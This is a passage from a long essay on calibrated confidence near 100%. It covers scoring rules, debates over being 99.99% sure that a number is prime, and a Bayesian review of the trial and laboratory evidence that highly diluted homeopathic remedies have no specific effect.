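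An error of 0.23 percentage points is large compared with the prices of the cheap Polymarket contracts. The figures imply that these contracts cost about 1.2 cents on average and paid out slightly less than 1% of the time, so buyers who held them to the end would have lost about 19% of their money. This estimate is imprecise, even with 100 million purchases. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. Many of the purchases were bets on the same outcomes, so they provide much less independent evidence than 100 million separate bets would. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every event equal weight instead of every dollar, buyers gained 4%.

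Market prices are also of little use for studying confidence beyond 99%. Kalshi's contracts trade between 1 and 99 cents, so no price there can correspond to 99.99%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to study calibration but left out prices below 5 cents or above 95, because the smallest possible price change there makes a large difference to the log odds. Even at moderate prices, the same price can correspond to different probabilities depending on the subject. On Kalshi, a price of 75 cents corresponded to about 89% for political events and 69% for the weather.

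A prediction market price isn't exactly anyone's credence. A trader who is certain of an outcome has little reason to pay 99.9 cents today for a dollar next year. So markets show that a large group's probabilities can be close to the truth near 0% and 100%, but they don't show whether anyone can be reliably right 99.99% of the time.

### What a false claim of 100% costs

Calibration can't be the only measure of a good forecaster. *Calibeating* (2022) gives an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster predicts rain with probability 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry days, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

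The *Brier score* distinguishes between them. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second scores 1/4. The score is the sum of two parts, one for calibration and one for how well the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones.

The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In decibels, the penalty is −10 × log₁₀ of that probability. If a claim proves false, the penalty is 20 decibels for someone who held it at 99%, 40 at 99.99%, and 60 at 99.9999%. At 100%, the penalty is infinite because the forecaster gave the truth a probability of zero. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a false claim is 0.9998 at 99.99% and 1 at 100%.

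Both scores encourage honesty, in the sense that forecasters expect the lowest penalty if they state their real credences. But the scores differ greatly in what they charge for rounding. Suppose a woman makes 10,000 claims that each deserve 99.99%, and exactly one of them is false:

| Confidence she states | Total Brier penalty | Total logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.98 | about 456 decibels |
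| 99.99% | 0.9999 | about 44 decibels |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Suppose someone is right 99.99% of the time about a certain kind of claim. Under the Brier score, rounding her confidence up to 100% barely raises her expected penalty, while rounding down to 99% nearly doubles it. Under the logarithmic score, rounding down multiplies her expected penalty by about ten, but rounding up makes it infinite, because a single error at 100% confidence carries an infinite penalty.

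The logarithmic score is closely connected with Bayes's rule. If two forecasters' penalties differ by 20 decibels, the events they forecast provide 20 decibels of evidence for one set of probabilities over the other. The penalty is infinite when something happens that a forecaster gave probability zero, because the event rules out that forecaster's set of probabilities completely, just as a tail rules out a two-headed coin. This can seem absurd, since one mistyped 0% would put an excellent forecaster behind somebody who says 50% to every question. A tournament organizer who wants to allow for slips can use the Brier score or refuse forecasts of 0% and 100%. But the Brier score hardly distinguishes between 100% and 99.99%, so it is a poor way to find out whether someone who says "100%" should have said "99.99%".

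### Whether anyone can be 99.99% sure that 53 is prime

When we have no record of thousands of claims, we can imagine one. Yudkowsky argued in *Infinite Certainty* that being 99.99% confident of a claim implies that you could make 10,000 independent statements, each deserving equal confidence, and be wrong only about once. He thought that "2 + 2 = 4" might deserve 99.99%, because it is extremely simple and everybody takes it for granted, but that "53 is a prime number" would not. The 10,000 statements couldn't all be about prime numbers, since each would need its own method of checking, and he thought anyone who tried to produce them would be wrong more than once. Confidence of 99.9999% would require a million statements, which would take about a year to make at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day.

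Yudkowsky mentioned an anecdote that Peter de Blanc told in a 2008 blog post, also called *Infinite Certainty*. In an online chat, de Blanc asked a friend how likely it was that 81,241 was prime, and the friend said "very", though it is 137 × 593. De Blanc then asked about 7. The friend gave it a probability of 1 and agreed to pay $100 if he ever found out that 7 wasn't prime. He made the same promise about 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, refused to make it about 27, and went on correctly accepting or refusing numbers up to 49. Then he accepted 51, which is 3 × 17. He pointed out that he had been awake for about 24 hours.

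One of the friend's thirteen promises was wrong. If he had been 99.99% reliable on each, the chance of a mistake among them would have been about one in 770. So he was overconfident about at least some of these numbers. But his mistake about 51 is hardly a reason to doubt that 7 is prime.

In 2013 Chris Hallquist, a member of LessWrong, replied that he *was* 99.99% sure that 53 is prime, and explained why. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no bigger than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so only 2, 3, 5 and 7 need checking. The last digit rules out 2 and 5. The nearest multiples of 3 are 51 and 54, and the nearest multiples of 7 are 49 and 56. Hallquist thought that de Blanc's friend had grown careless as the game went on, and would probably have refused 51 if he had asked himself whether he was as sure of it as he was of 7.

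Hallquist also found a gap in Yudkowsky's argument that another reader, Stuart Armstrong, had pointed out earlier. If a well-calibrated person holds 10,000 independent claims at 99.99%, about one of them should be false. It doesn't follow that someone who holds one claim at 99.99% must be able to come up with 9,999 others they are equally sure of. Armstrong said he could be very confident that such a list might exist without being able to write it. Writing a long list is a separate skill, and people get tired doing it. Hallquist began listing things he was sure of and soon typed "1 + 0 = 10" when he meant "1 + 9 = 10".

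Komponisto made a related complaint in *Advancing Certainty* and suggested replacing the exhausted speaker with a computer that applies a person's model of the world to thousands of cases at once. A commenter then tried to remove fatigue from Yudkowsky's version. He imagined a million fresh copies of himself, each answering a different question, and still expected to be very overconfident in tens of thousands of cases and wrong in several of them. So even without fatigue, people would still need to be able to tell which of their beliefs deserve extreme confidence. De Blanc's friend seems to have put 51 in the same group as 7 because 51 looked prime to him, whereas Hallquist put 53 there because he had tried dividing it by every prime he needed to check.

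The statements also have to be independent. Someone could make a million statements like "I won't win this lottery" and expect them all to be true, but a single mistake about how lotteries work could make many of them false. Another reader in the prime-number debate said that he could classify any four-digit number with more than 99.99% confidence. If his mistakes were independent, 99.99% accuracy would mean that he would probably make at least one mistake in classifying every number below 10,000, which he thought was ridiculous. He offered to bet at 100 to 1 that he could list all the primes below a million. As others pointed out, the mistakes in such a list aren't independent. If a program for finding primes works, its answers will all be right, and if it has a bug, many will probably be wrong. A person can therefore be 99.99% sure of each answer and almost as sure of the whole list.

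Phil Goetz, who wrote the gene-finding program, accepted in a follow-up post that somebody would probably notice if Wikipedia wrongly listed 53 as a prime. But he asked whether a reader who had found 1159 in one source could be 99.99% confident that it was prime. A commenter said yes, though he said he hadn't checked whether 1159 was prime. He would write a simple program and test it on small numbers, look 1159 up in a published table, and apply a primality test by hand. He put the chances of these checks failing at less than one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in 10 respectively, so the chance of all three failing would be less than one in a million if they fail independently.

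1159 isn't prime, because it is 19 times 61. Goetz may have chosen it on purpose. One reader suspected it wasn't prime as soon as he saw it, and confirmed this in less than a minute. The commenter's reasoning about his three checks was sound, and any of them would almost certainly have exposed the mistake. But being able to do a check, without doing it, gives no reason to be confident of its result.

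Yudkowsky's thought experiment is therefore a good way to notice overconfidence, but it can't set an upper limit on how much confidence a particular claim deserves. A woman who says she is 99.99% sure that homeopathy doesn't work doesn't need to list 9,999 other equally well-supported claims. But she should be able to explain how this claim differs from things she was once equally sure of and got wrong.

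As a compromise, Armstrong suggested making a hundred equally risky statements in one narrow field and extrapolating from the error rate. Someone who is 99.99% sure that homeopathy doesn't work might list a hundred treatments that she believes, for similar reasons, don't work, and look each one up. If she found several mistakes, she would have to lower her confidence or explain why her evidence about homeopathy is better. If she found none, she could rule out an error rate above about 3%. She would need to rely on the evidence about homeopathy itself to justify going from 97% to 99.99%.

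## What the evidence on homeopathy shows

Samuel Hahnemann, a German physician, introduced homeopathy in 1796. He held that "like cures like", meaning that a substance that causes symptoms in healthy people can treat the same symptoms in sick people. For example, caffeine keeps people awake, so a typical homeopathic remedy for insomnia is based on caffeine, as *Working with patients' treatment expectations* explains. He also held that diluting and shaking a remedy makes it stronger.

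### What the remedies contain

To make a 1C remedy, a homeopath mixes one part of the starting substance with 99 parts of water or alcohol and shakes it. One part of that mixture with 99 fresh parts makes 2C, and so on. After twelve steps, at 12C, the dilution is 100¹², or one part in 10²⁴. (Some manufacturers dilute tenfold at each step and write X or D, so 24X is the same dilution as 12C.)

A mole of any substance contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. A mole of caffeine weighs 194 grams, roughly what there is in two thousand cups of coffee. Suppose a homeopath dissolves it in ten liters of warm water and then makes ten liters of each further dilution, throwing the rest away:

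| Dilution | Average number of caffeine molecules left in the ten liters |
|---|---|
| 3C | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 6C | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| 12C | 0.6 |
| 30C | 6 × 10⁻³⁷ |

At 12C, there is about a 45% chance that the ten liters contain any caffeine, and a single dose is far smaller than ten liters. At 30C, the homeopath would have to make more than 10³⁶ batches to expect one molecule of caffeine among them. Together, those batches would take up about fifteen trillion times the volume of the Earth.

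Defenders of homeopathy accept this arithmetic. They believe that a highly diluted preparation keeps a "memory" of the original substance, according to *Evidence on the effectiveness of homeopathy for treating health conditions* (2015), a review by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council.

The dilution arithmetic doesn't apply to every product labelled homeopathic. At 3C the caffeine remains at a millionth of its original strength, and a 1X remedy is only a tenfold dilution, which could easily have an ordinary drug effect or be poisonous. *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment* (Hamre, Glockmann and colleagues, 2023) examined six earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. In the five with usable data, only 29% to 39% of the trials exclusively used remedies diluted to 12C or more.

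### The claim to be judged

A visit to a homeopath includes a long conversation as well as a remedy. Thompson and Weiss (2006), in *Homeopathy*, followed 18 patients through five visits each at Bristol Homeopathic Hospital, assuming that the consultation is itself a treatment, which it may well be. People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway.

A placebo-controlled trial separates the effect of the remedy from these other influences, because both groups see the homeopath and only one gets the real pills. In *Homeopathy for preventing and treating health conditions*, a review for the Australian government, Maurin, Rogers and colleagues (2024) found that patients with recurrent colds and throat infections may use fewer antibiotics when given homeopathy than when given nothing (two trials, 306 people), but they seemed to use about the same amount as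 patients given a placebo (two trials, 377 people).

The claim at issue here is that *highly diluted remedies, at about 12C and beyond, have no specific effect on any illness*. Some homeopaths object to testing the remedy alone because they think the conversation and the remedy belong together. That is a fair reason to study the whole treatment, but the claim is only about the remedy. Someone who believes it can also believe that homeopaths help their patients, and that a 1X zinc lozenge, which is diluted only tenfold, might affect a cold.

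Most of the trials used lower dilutions, or mixtures of high and low, so they test something broader than this claim. A real effect in a pooled analysis could therefore come from ordinary chemistry.

### Better trials, smaller effects

The first big meta-analysis favoured homeopathy. *Are the clinical effects of homoeopathy placebo effects?* (Linde, Clausius and colleagues, 1997) pooled 89 placebo-controlled trials and found that the odds of a good outcome were 2.45 times as high with the remedy as with placebo. If 50% of patients improved with placebo, about 71% would improve with the remedy. In the 26 higher-quality trials, the odds were only 1.66 times as high, which would mean about 62% improving.

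The best-known negative study appeared in the *Lancet* in 2005. Shang and colleagues collected 110 placebo-controlled trials of homeopathy and matched each with a randomly chosen trial of conventional medicine for the same disorder and type of outcome. In both sets, small or badly designed trials gave more favorable results, so they then looked only at the large, well-designed ones. The odds ratios here are inverted where necessary so that a figure above 1 favors the treatment. The eight remaining homeopathy trials had an odds ratio of 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.54), and the six remaining conventional trials had an odds ratio of 1.72 (1.18 to 2.56). The conventional treatments still showed a benefit, but the interval for homeopathy includes 1, so its result was compatible with no effect.

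Hamre and colleagues set out several objections from homeopathy researchers. The comparison depends on matched pairs, but the eight trials and the six were no longer matched. More of the homeopathy trials were well designed (21 of the 110, against 9). The result also depends on what counts as "large". Lüdtke and Rutten (2008) reanalyzed all 21 well-designed homeopathy trials and got an odds ratio of 1.32 (interval 1.01 to 1.69), which was just statistically significant. When they included only the largest trials, the effect was significant with 14 to 20 trials, except 17, but not with 13 or fewer.

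These objections are mostly correct. Even the gap between 1.14 and 1.72 could be due to chance (the probability of one at least that big, if there were no real difference, is about 10%). The objections undermine the idea that the eight trials proved homeopathy useless, since eight trials can't distinguish no effect from a small one. But they do little to show that homeopathy works. Either a weak remedy or a little leftover bias would be expected to produce an effect whose statistical significance depends on whether you count sixteen trials or seventeen.

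Hamre and colleagues also accuse Shang and colleagues of circular reasoning for assuming at the outset that bias could explain the benefits of homeopathy. But Shang's team put the conventional trials through the same procedure, and the results could have favored homeopathy.

### The trials nobody published

If researchers publish their successes but not their failures, even a perfect analysis of the published trials will be too favorable. Trial registries, where researchers are supposed to announce a trial before it starts, provide one way to check for this. Gartlehner, Emprechtinger and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the magnitude of reporting bias in trials of homeopathy*, found 90 completed or probably completed trials that had been registered at least two years earlier. Of these, 34 (38%) had never been published. Of the 56 that had, a quarter had changed their main outcome or when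 they measured it. The researchers also found 193 published randomized trials, and could find a registration for fewer than half of them.

*Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of non-individualised homeopathic treatment* (Mathie, Ramparsad and colleagues, 2017) pooled 54 trials in which everybody with a given complaint got the same product. The average benefit was 0.33 standard deviations, which would put the typical treated patient ahead of about 63% of the placebo patients. To see whether registration mattered, Gartlehner and colleagues took the 19 of these trials published since trial registries became available. The average benefit was 0.53 standard deviations in the 13 unregistered trials and 0.14 in the 6 registered ones, which wasn't significantly different from zero.

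In replies to *Assessing the magnitude of reporting bias in trials of homeopathy* printed by the journal, critics repeatedly objected that the difference between 0.53 and 0.14 wasn't statistically significant either. This is true, and unsurprising with 19 trials. Mathie replied that the new analysis added nothing, because his own had already rested on the three trials he considered reliable, which were all among the six registered ones and had shown no significant effect. That seems right too, but it doesn't support homeopathy.

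Others replied that publication bias is just as bad in conventional medicine. Gartlehner and colleagues had mentioned this themselves, citing studies in which about a third of registered trials at German and American institutions went unpublished. But the same amount of bias weakens the evidence more for a treatment with a small average effect than for one with a large effect. Drug companies also have to show regulators all their trial data, published or not, before a drug is approved, while makers of homeopathic products mostly don't.

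Analyses can contain mistakes as well. Retraction Watch's *Paper on homeopathy for ADHD retracted for 'deficiencies'* (2023) reports that a journal retracted a favorable meta-analysis of homeopathy for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Two of its authors agreed to the retraction, but the first author did not. The authors said it was good that the error had come to light but that they would have preferred a correction.

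### The most favorable reading

Hamre and colleagues are the strongest recent advocates of the view that the trials support homeopathy. They didn't run a new meta-analysis but reviewed six old ones, covering 182 different trials. All five that reported a result for their complete set of trials found a significant benefit. Four reported results for high-quality trials alone, and three of those still found one:

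| Meta-analysis | Kind of homeopathy | All trials | High-quality trials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linde and colleagues (1997) | Any | Odds ratio 2.45 (89 trials) | Odds ratio 1.66 (26 trials) |
| Shang and colleagues (2005), as reanalyzed by Lüdtke and Rutten | Any | Not reported | Odds ratio 1.32 (21 trials) |
| Mathie and colleagues (2014) | Remedy chosen for each patient | Odds ratio 1.53 (22 trials) | Odds ratio 1.98 (3 trials) |
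| Mathie and colleagues (2017) | Same remedy for everyone | 0.33 standard deviations (54 trials) | 0.18 standard deviations, not significant (3 trials) |

"Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment", a 2023 systematic review of meta-analyses, rated the evidence for an effect beyond placebo as "high" quality for individually chosen remedies and "moderate" for the rest, and found no support for the idea that homeopathy is no better than placebo.

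Netzwerk Homöopathie's *Inside the data fog* replied that this review of six meta-analyses merely repeated old studies and relied on a serious methodological error. The first criticism is fair, because 94 of the 182 trials were in more than one meta-analysis, so the six are not independent confirmations. Reviewing them together also does not account for trials missing from all six.

Hamre and colleagues also mistakenly reverse the results of the registration study, giving the benefit as 0.53 in registered trials and 0.14 in unregistered ones. The error doesn't affect their table, but a reader who saw only their account would think that registration had made homeopathy look better.

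The third row should give a skeptic pause. Homeopaths have long complained that most trials are unfair because they give everyone with the same disease the same remedy. Vithoulkas (2017), in *Serious mistakes in meta-analysis of homeopathic research*, says that homeopathy treats the whole person, so each patient needs their own remedy. Trials can test this by having a homeopath interview each patient and prescribe a remedy, after which a pharmacist secretly gives half of the patients a placebo. Mathie, Lloyd and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised placebo-controlled trials of individualised homeopathic treatment*, pooled trials like this. The effect grew when they kept only the most reliable trials, whereas an effect caused by bias would normally shrink.

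But the rise to 1.98 rests on three trials, and the interval runs from 1.16 to 3.38. Mathie and colleagues thought three trials were too few for a decisive answer. They judged 29 of their 32 trials to have an unclear or high risk of bias and described the overall quality as low or unclear, so it is hard to see how the same evidence became "high" quality nine years later. Gartlehner and colleagues wanted to repeat their check on these trials too but couldn't, because only one had been registered. Other trials of individual prescribing have found no benefit over placebo. *Homeopathy—a therapeutic option for medical practice?* cites one, a 1997 headache study in Munich.

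Hamre and colleagues report that, oddly, in the analysis of individually chosen remedies, trials using dilutions below 12C, where some of the substance may be left, showed no significant benefit, while the rest did. A homeopath could say that strength through dilution predicts this. But the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one needn't itself be significant, and there are too few trials to conclude much in either direction.

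### Condition by condition

Pooling trials of hay fever with trials of headaches tests whether homeopathy ever does anything, but a patient wants to know whether it works for one illness. In 2015, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council assessed the evidence for each condition separately. It examined 57 systematic reviews containing 176 studies and concluded that there was no health condition for which reliable evidence showed homeopathy was effective. It counted evidence as reliable only if it came from good-quality, well-designed studies with enough participants for a meaningful result.

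Newspapers reported the NHMRC review as finding that homeopathy doesn't work. The Homeopathy Research Institute objects to that in a text Penrose reposted as *The Australian Report*, quoting NHMRC's chief executive, Anne Kelso, who said in 2019 that "the review did not conclude that homeopathy was ineffective". She was right, because the studies suggested no benefit for some conditions, and for others there were too few decent studies to draw a conclusion. A lack of reliable evidence that a remedy works is weaker grounds for rejecting it than evidence that it doesn't work, particularly when nobody has run a large trial.

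Maurin and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2024, this time assessing the trials themselves. They covered 93 studies of 20 conditions that Australians commonly take to homeopaths, and 67 of the studies had a placebo group. Compared with placebo, homeopathy possibly reduced medication use in people with hay fever and similar allergies (one trial, 108 people) and the severity of eczema (three trials, 172 people). They rated both findings as low certainty, which means the true effect could be very different. They found, also with low certainty, little or no effect on about twenty other outcomes, including insomnia, diarrhea and back pain. For many more outcomes, they couldn't tell whether homeopathy had an effect.

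Two apparent successes in a couple of dozen comparisons, both from small trials, would not be surprising if the remedies were inert. Maurin and colleagues left out 89 studies that weren't in English, but thought these were unlikely to change the overall findings. There were also 192 registered trials still unfinished when they searched in July 2022.

### If there were nothing to find

Sigurdson, Sainani and Ioannidis (2023) used homeopathy as an example of a "null field", one in which there are no true effects to discover. If homeopathy is a null field, the average benefit in its trials, such as the 0.33 standard deviations in the 54 trials above, is due to bias. It shows how large a benefit ordinary researchers can report through small samples, weak blinding and selective publication when the treatment has no effect.

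This can't be used as evidence that homeopathy doesn't work, because that is its starting assumption. It does explain how an inert pill can have so many positive trials, which puzzles many people. Effects of this size can arise without fraud.

Every field has biased trials, so finding bias doesn't show that homeopathy has no effect. The best test is whether the effect shrinks as the trials get better. For remedies in general, and for fixed remedies, it shrinks toward zero, though it is still statistically significant in two of the three meta-analyses. For individually chosen remedies it doesn't shrink, but that result rests on three trials. Together, the clinical trials fit either no specific effect or a small one, and fit very badly with the large effects that homeopaths often describe from their own practice.

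Some defenders of homeopathy say that people conclude it has no effect, rather than a small one, only because of "plausibility bias". Some critics think the trials are enough to support that conclusion without considering the chemistry.

### The water memory experiment

Hamre and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which, they say, highly diluted preparations have had "partially replicable" effects on cells, plants and animals. Frass, Etter-Kalberer and colleagues (2023) say in *Letter to the Editor regarding the article by Borkens Y, Endruscheit U* that 70% of about 200 experiments showed a difference. A cell in a dish can't have a placebo response, so a solid result of this kind would be stronger evidence than many more trials of hay fever pills.

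The most famous attempt came in June 1988, when *Nature* published a paper from the laboratory of the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste. His team worked with basophils, white blood cells that release their contents when they meet a certain antibody. They reported that the cells still reacted to antibody diluted so far that no molecule of it could be left. A manufacturer of homeopathic products was paying two of the paper's authors.

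*Nature*'s editor, John Maddox, had agreed to publish on condition that he could send observers. He went himself that July, with Walter Stewart, who investigated scientific misconduct, and the magician James Randi. While the laboratory staff knew which tubes held the diluted antibody and which held plain water, they got their usual results. The effect disappeared after the visitors had the tubes coded and taped the code to the ceiling in an envelope so that nobody could look at it. The visitors also noticed that repeated counts of the same cells had agreed more closely than chance should allow, which suggests that the counter's expectations had influenced her results.

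Benveniste protested that the investigators had judged years of work on a handful of tests done under terrible conditions. But bad conditions would not explain why the effect appeared that week only when people knew which tube was which. In 1993 a group in London followed his method as closely as they could and reported in *Nature* that they found no such effect.

According to one response to Gartlehner and colleagues, skeptics ignore the pharmacologist Madeleine Ennis's later work on basophils, which had positive results, and one skeptic even described it as negative. If so, the complaint is justified. But as with the clinical trials, a count of positive results, whether one laboratory's or 70% of 200, means little until we know how many of the experimenters could tell which tube was which and how many experiments were never written up.

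## Calculating a degree of belief that homeopathy does not work

Bayes's rule can show how much positive trials should count when biased research could have produced them. The claim to be judged is still that remedies diluted to about 12C or beyond have no specific effect on any illness. A woman who wants to know how sure of it she should be has three hypotheses to compare:

- W: at least one of these remedies has a specific effect on some illness.
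- B: none of them does, but bias, chance and selective publication produce positive trials anyway.
- N: none of them does, and the published record is free of such bias.

Suppose she starts with a credence of one in a million in W and 0.1 in B, which leaves about 0.9 for N. Suppose also that a published trial comes out positive half the time if either W or B is true, and one time in twenty, by luck, if N is true. As positive trials come in, her credences change like this:

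| Positive trials in a row | W | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 in 190,000 | 53% | 47% |
| 2 | 1 in 109,000 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 1 in 101,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | nearly 100% | about 1 in a billion |

W becomes ten times more probable and then stops rising. If L is the probability of all the results given W, which is also their probability given B, and M is their probability given N, Bayes's rule gives:

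P(W | results) = P(W) × L / (P(W) × L + P(B) × L + P(N) × M)

Each positive trial makes M ten times smaller relative to L. Once M is negligible, L cancels out and the probability of W is P(W) / (P(W) + P(B)), which is 10⁻⁶ / 0.100001, or almost exactly one in 100,000. Any mixture of successes and failures that is equally likely on W and on B also leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged.

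If she hadn't thought of B, she would have compared W only with N. Each positive trial would then have multiplied the odds for W by ten, so six of them would have taken her from one in a million to about even odds, and ten would have made her 99.99% sure that homeopathy works.

The answer depends heavily on the prior for W. With B still at 0.1, and enough positive trials to eliminate N:

| Prior for W | W after the trials | Log odds against W |
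|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 11 | 10 decibels |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 30 decibels |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 100,000 | 50 decibels |
| 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 10 million | 70 decibels |

The trials add at most 10 decibels in any row, so people who disagreed enormously before the trials still do afterwards. Even 10 decibels is generous, because 0.1 is a low prior for B. Failed trials often go unpublished in conventional medicine too, so a well-informed reader would have expected some bias before seeing any homeopathy trials. If B starts at 0.9, the trials raise the odds of W by only about a tenth.

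### Evidence so strong that it suggests a mistake

E. T. Jaynes analyzed a more extreme case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of his book *Probability Theory*. In 1954 the researchers Soal and Bateman reported on Gloria Stewart, who had tried to identify cards by telepathy. She had a one in five chance of guessing each card correctly. Random guessing would give about 7,420 correct answers in 37,100 attempts, with a standard deviation of 77, but Mrs Stewart reportedly got 9,410.

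That is a success rate of 25.4%, nearly 26 standard deviations above chance. If telepathy let her succeed at exactly that rate, the reported score would be about 10¹³⁶ times as probable as by chance. If telepathy and chance were the only possibilities, even someone who had given telepathy one chance in 10 billion would now have to be almost certain of it.

Jaynes wasn't persuaded, and he thought his doubts were rational. Somebody might have made mistakes in the records, left out the days when Mrs Stewart did badly, or invented the data. She might have used a little mirror that nobody noticed, to amuse herself. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended it. They could have produced the reported score about as easily as telepathy could, so the score doesn't favor telepathy. Telepathy can end up more probable than deception only if it started out more probable than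 all the kinds of deception put together.

For example, someone might start with one chance in a thousand of deception and one in 10 billion of telepathy. The score eliminates chance, and the remaining two hypotheses keep their ratio, so telepathy ends up at one in 10 million and deception at nearly 100%. A more impressive score wouldn't make telepathy more probable, because it would only eliminate chance more thoroughly. According to Jaynes, later investigations of Soal's experiments also supported deception.

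Jaynes acknowledged that "a person may tell the truth and not be believed", even by people who are reasoning correctly. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. They changed their minds after stones fell at L'Aigle in France in 1803 and left fragments that scientists could examine. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and a colleague developed a far more precise way of analyzing signals. He thought that a claim of a 50% improvement would have persuaded people at once, but claiming an improvement of orders of magnitude made them suspect that he was a charlatan. He won them over by giving away the computer programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

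The homeopathy trials are less suspicious than Mrs Stewart's score in one way, because many teams ran them and one dishonest researcher can't account for them all. But selective publication doesn't require dishonesty and can affect every team. As with telepathy, more results of the same kind won't settle the question, but results that doubters can check for themselves might.

### Finding a prior by imagining results

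Few people have any feeling for the difference between one chance in a million and one in a billion. In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), the chapter that contains the telepathy analysis, Jaynes recommends a method from the statistician I. J. Good. You imagine an experiment and ask how much evidence would leave you completely unsure whether to believe the claim. Your prior must be as far below even odds as that evidence would raise it.

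Suppose a man claims to know by telepathy which number from 1 to 10 you have written down. Each right answer is ten times as probable if he is telepathic as if he is guessing, so it adds 10 decibels of evidence for telepathy. Someone who would be undecided after ten right answers in a row must have started at −100 decibels, or one chance in 10 billion, which was Jaynes's own figure for telepathy.

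Suppose a woman is repeatedly given two identical bottles, one with a 30C remedy and the other with plain water, and has to tell which is which from their effects on a patient. If the remedy works, she is always right, and if it doesn't, she is guessing, so each right answer doubles the odds that it works. If seven right answers in a row would leave you thinking it as likely as not that the remedy works, your prior probability that it works was about one in 128. Thirteen correspond to about one in 8,000, twenty to about one in a million, and twenty-seven to about one in 134 million. These are close to the four priors in the table above.

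The method works only if you imagine that trickery and mistakes are impossible. Jaynes's figure of −100 decibels assumed that telepathy and chance were the only explanations. Imagining this is hard, because after fifteen right answers most people would start to wonder whether someone had marked the bottles, and would ask for more answers than their doubt about homeopathy alone requires. So the method probably makes people's priors look lower than they are.

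### What the dilution figure measures

David Gorski, a cancer surgeon who writes for the blog Science-Based Medicine, accepted that diluting a remedy might conceivably make it stronger. But he thought the odds were about as small as the proportion of the starting substance in a 30C remedy, which he gave as one in 10⁶⁰. That would be 600 decibels against homeopathy.

Homeopaths claim that the water acts without any molecules of the original substance, so the degree of belief that homeopathy does not work depends on how likely that claim is to be true. A 30C dilution weakens a solution by a factor of 10⁶⁰, but this factor is not the odds against the remedy's working. The chance that some of the substance is left is not the probability that the remedy works either, because a leftover molecule would do the patient no good.

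Using the dilution as a probability also gives strange results. A 200C remedy would have one chance in 10⁴⁰⁰ of working, so it would be 10³⁴⁰ times less likely to work than a 30C remedy. But if a 30C remedy turned out to work, we would no longer think a 200C remedy was hopeless, because the same error in our understanding of water would probably explain both.

Gorski's other remarks suggest that he doesn't hold a credence of 10⁻⁶⁰. He says that homeopathy would force people to rethink the science if it reproducibly cured incurable diseases, such as metastatic pancreatic cancer. Suppose that one such patient in a thousand would recover anyway, and that a working remedy cures everyone. Each cure would add 30 decibels of evidence, so getting from 10⁻⁶⁰ to even odds would take twenty cures in a row, even with no chance of fraud or misdiagnosis. Most people, probably including Gorski, would be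 baffled long before that. He may well have meant the comparison as a vivid way of saying "practically zero", but people who repeat it as a calculation are mistaken.

### How low the chemistry can push it

The argument from chemistry is that none of the original substance remains, and that a liquid can't pass on the effects of something no longer in it. As with the collider's safety argument, the probability of W is at least the chance that this argument fails multiplied by the probability of W if it does.

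The arithmetic of dilution is very secure. The claim that water can't carry the effect without the substance is less certain, but two considerations that are at least partly independent support it. The first is theoretical. The molecules in liquid water rearrange themselves within trillionths of a second, and nobody knows of any way for them to store a lasting record of caffeine. Makers of homeopathic pills usually drip the liquid onto sugar and let it dry, so the record would also have to survive without the water.

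The other comes from daily laboratory work. Chemists constantly dilute and mix solutions to calibrate their instruments, and pharmacologists test drugs at lower and lower doses until the effect disappears. If diluting and shaking preserved or strengthened a substance's effects, they should often have noticed. A homeopath could reply that the effect appears only in sick people who take a remedy that matches their symptoms, in which case ordinary laboratory work might miss it.

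Rough numbers for these are:

- The chance that the theoretical argument is wrong is one in 1,000. This is the figure Ord and colleagues used for a solid-looking risk report. The physics and chemistry of water have had far more checking than any report. On the other hand, "no mechanism could do this" is harder to check than a calculation, because it covers mechanisms that nobody has thought of.
- The chance that laboratories would have missed the effect, if the theory is wrong, is one in ten.
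- The chance that some homeopathic remedy then helps some illness is also one in ten. Most candidate drugs fail, even when scientists have good reasons to expect them to work. But there are thousands of homeopathic remedies, and W needs only one of them to help with one illness.

Multiplying the three numbers gives one in 100,000, but none of them is a measurement. History gives some support for the figure of one in 1,000, since claims that needed well-tested physics to be wrong, such as perpetual motion machines, have a very poor record. Meteorites are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because the laws of mechanics never ruled out stones falling from the sky. But nobody has compiled a list of a thousand comparable claims and found that only one was true. Someone could defend one in 100 or one in 10,000 instead, which would put W at one in 10,000 or one in a million, respectively.

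A figure like one in a billion is much harder to defend, because it would require, for example, being 99.99999% sure that the argument from chemistry is sound. Adding more facts about water doesn't help much, because the arguments all assume that known physics covers everything relevant that happens in a bottle or a patient. If that assumption is false, they could all fail together. So the chemistry can't justify a value of W below about one in a million, and the best single estimate is about one in 100,000.

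### Whether a low prior is a bias

Gorski belongs to a group of doctors who think medicine should take such priors into account when evaluating treatments. Evidence-based medicine, the movement that made randomized trials the main test of a treatment, gives little weight to basic science. Kimball Atwood, a physician in the group, thinks this was an understandable oversight. In Science-Based Medicine's *Prior Probability: The Dirty Little Secret of “Evidence-Based Alternative Medicine”*, he says it never occurred to the movement's founders that people would use their methods to weigh trials of very implausible treatments against well-established facts about nature.

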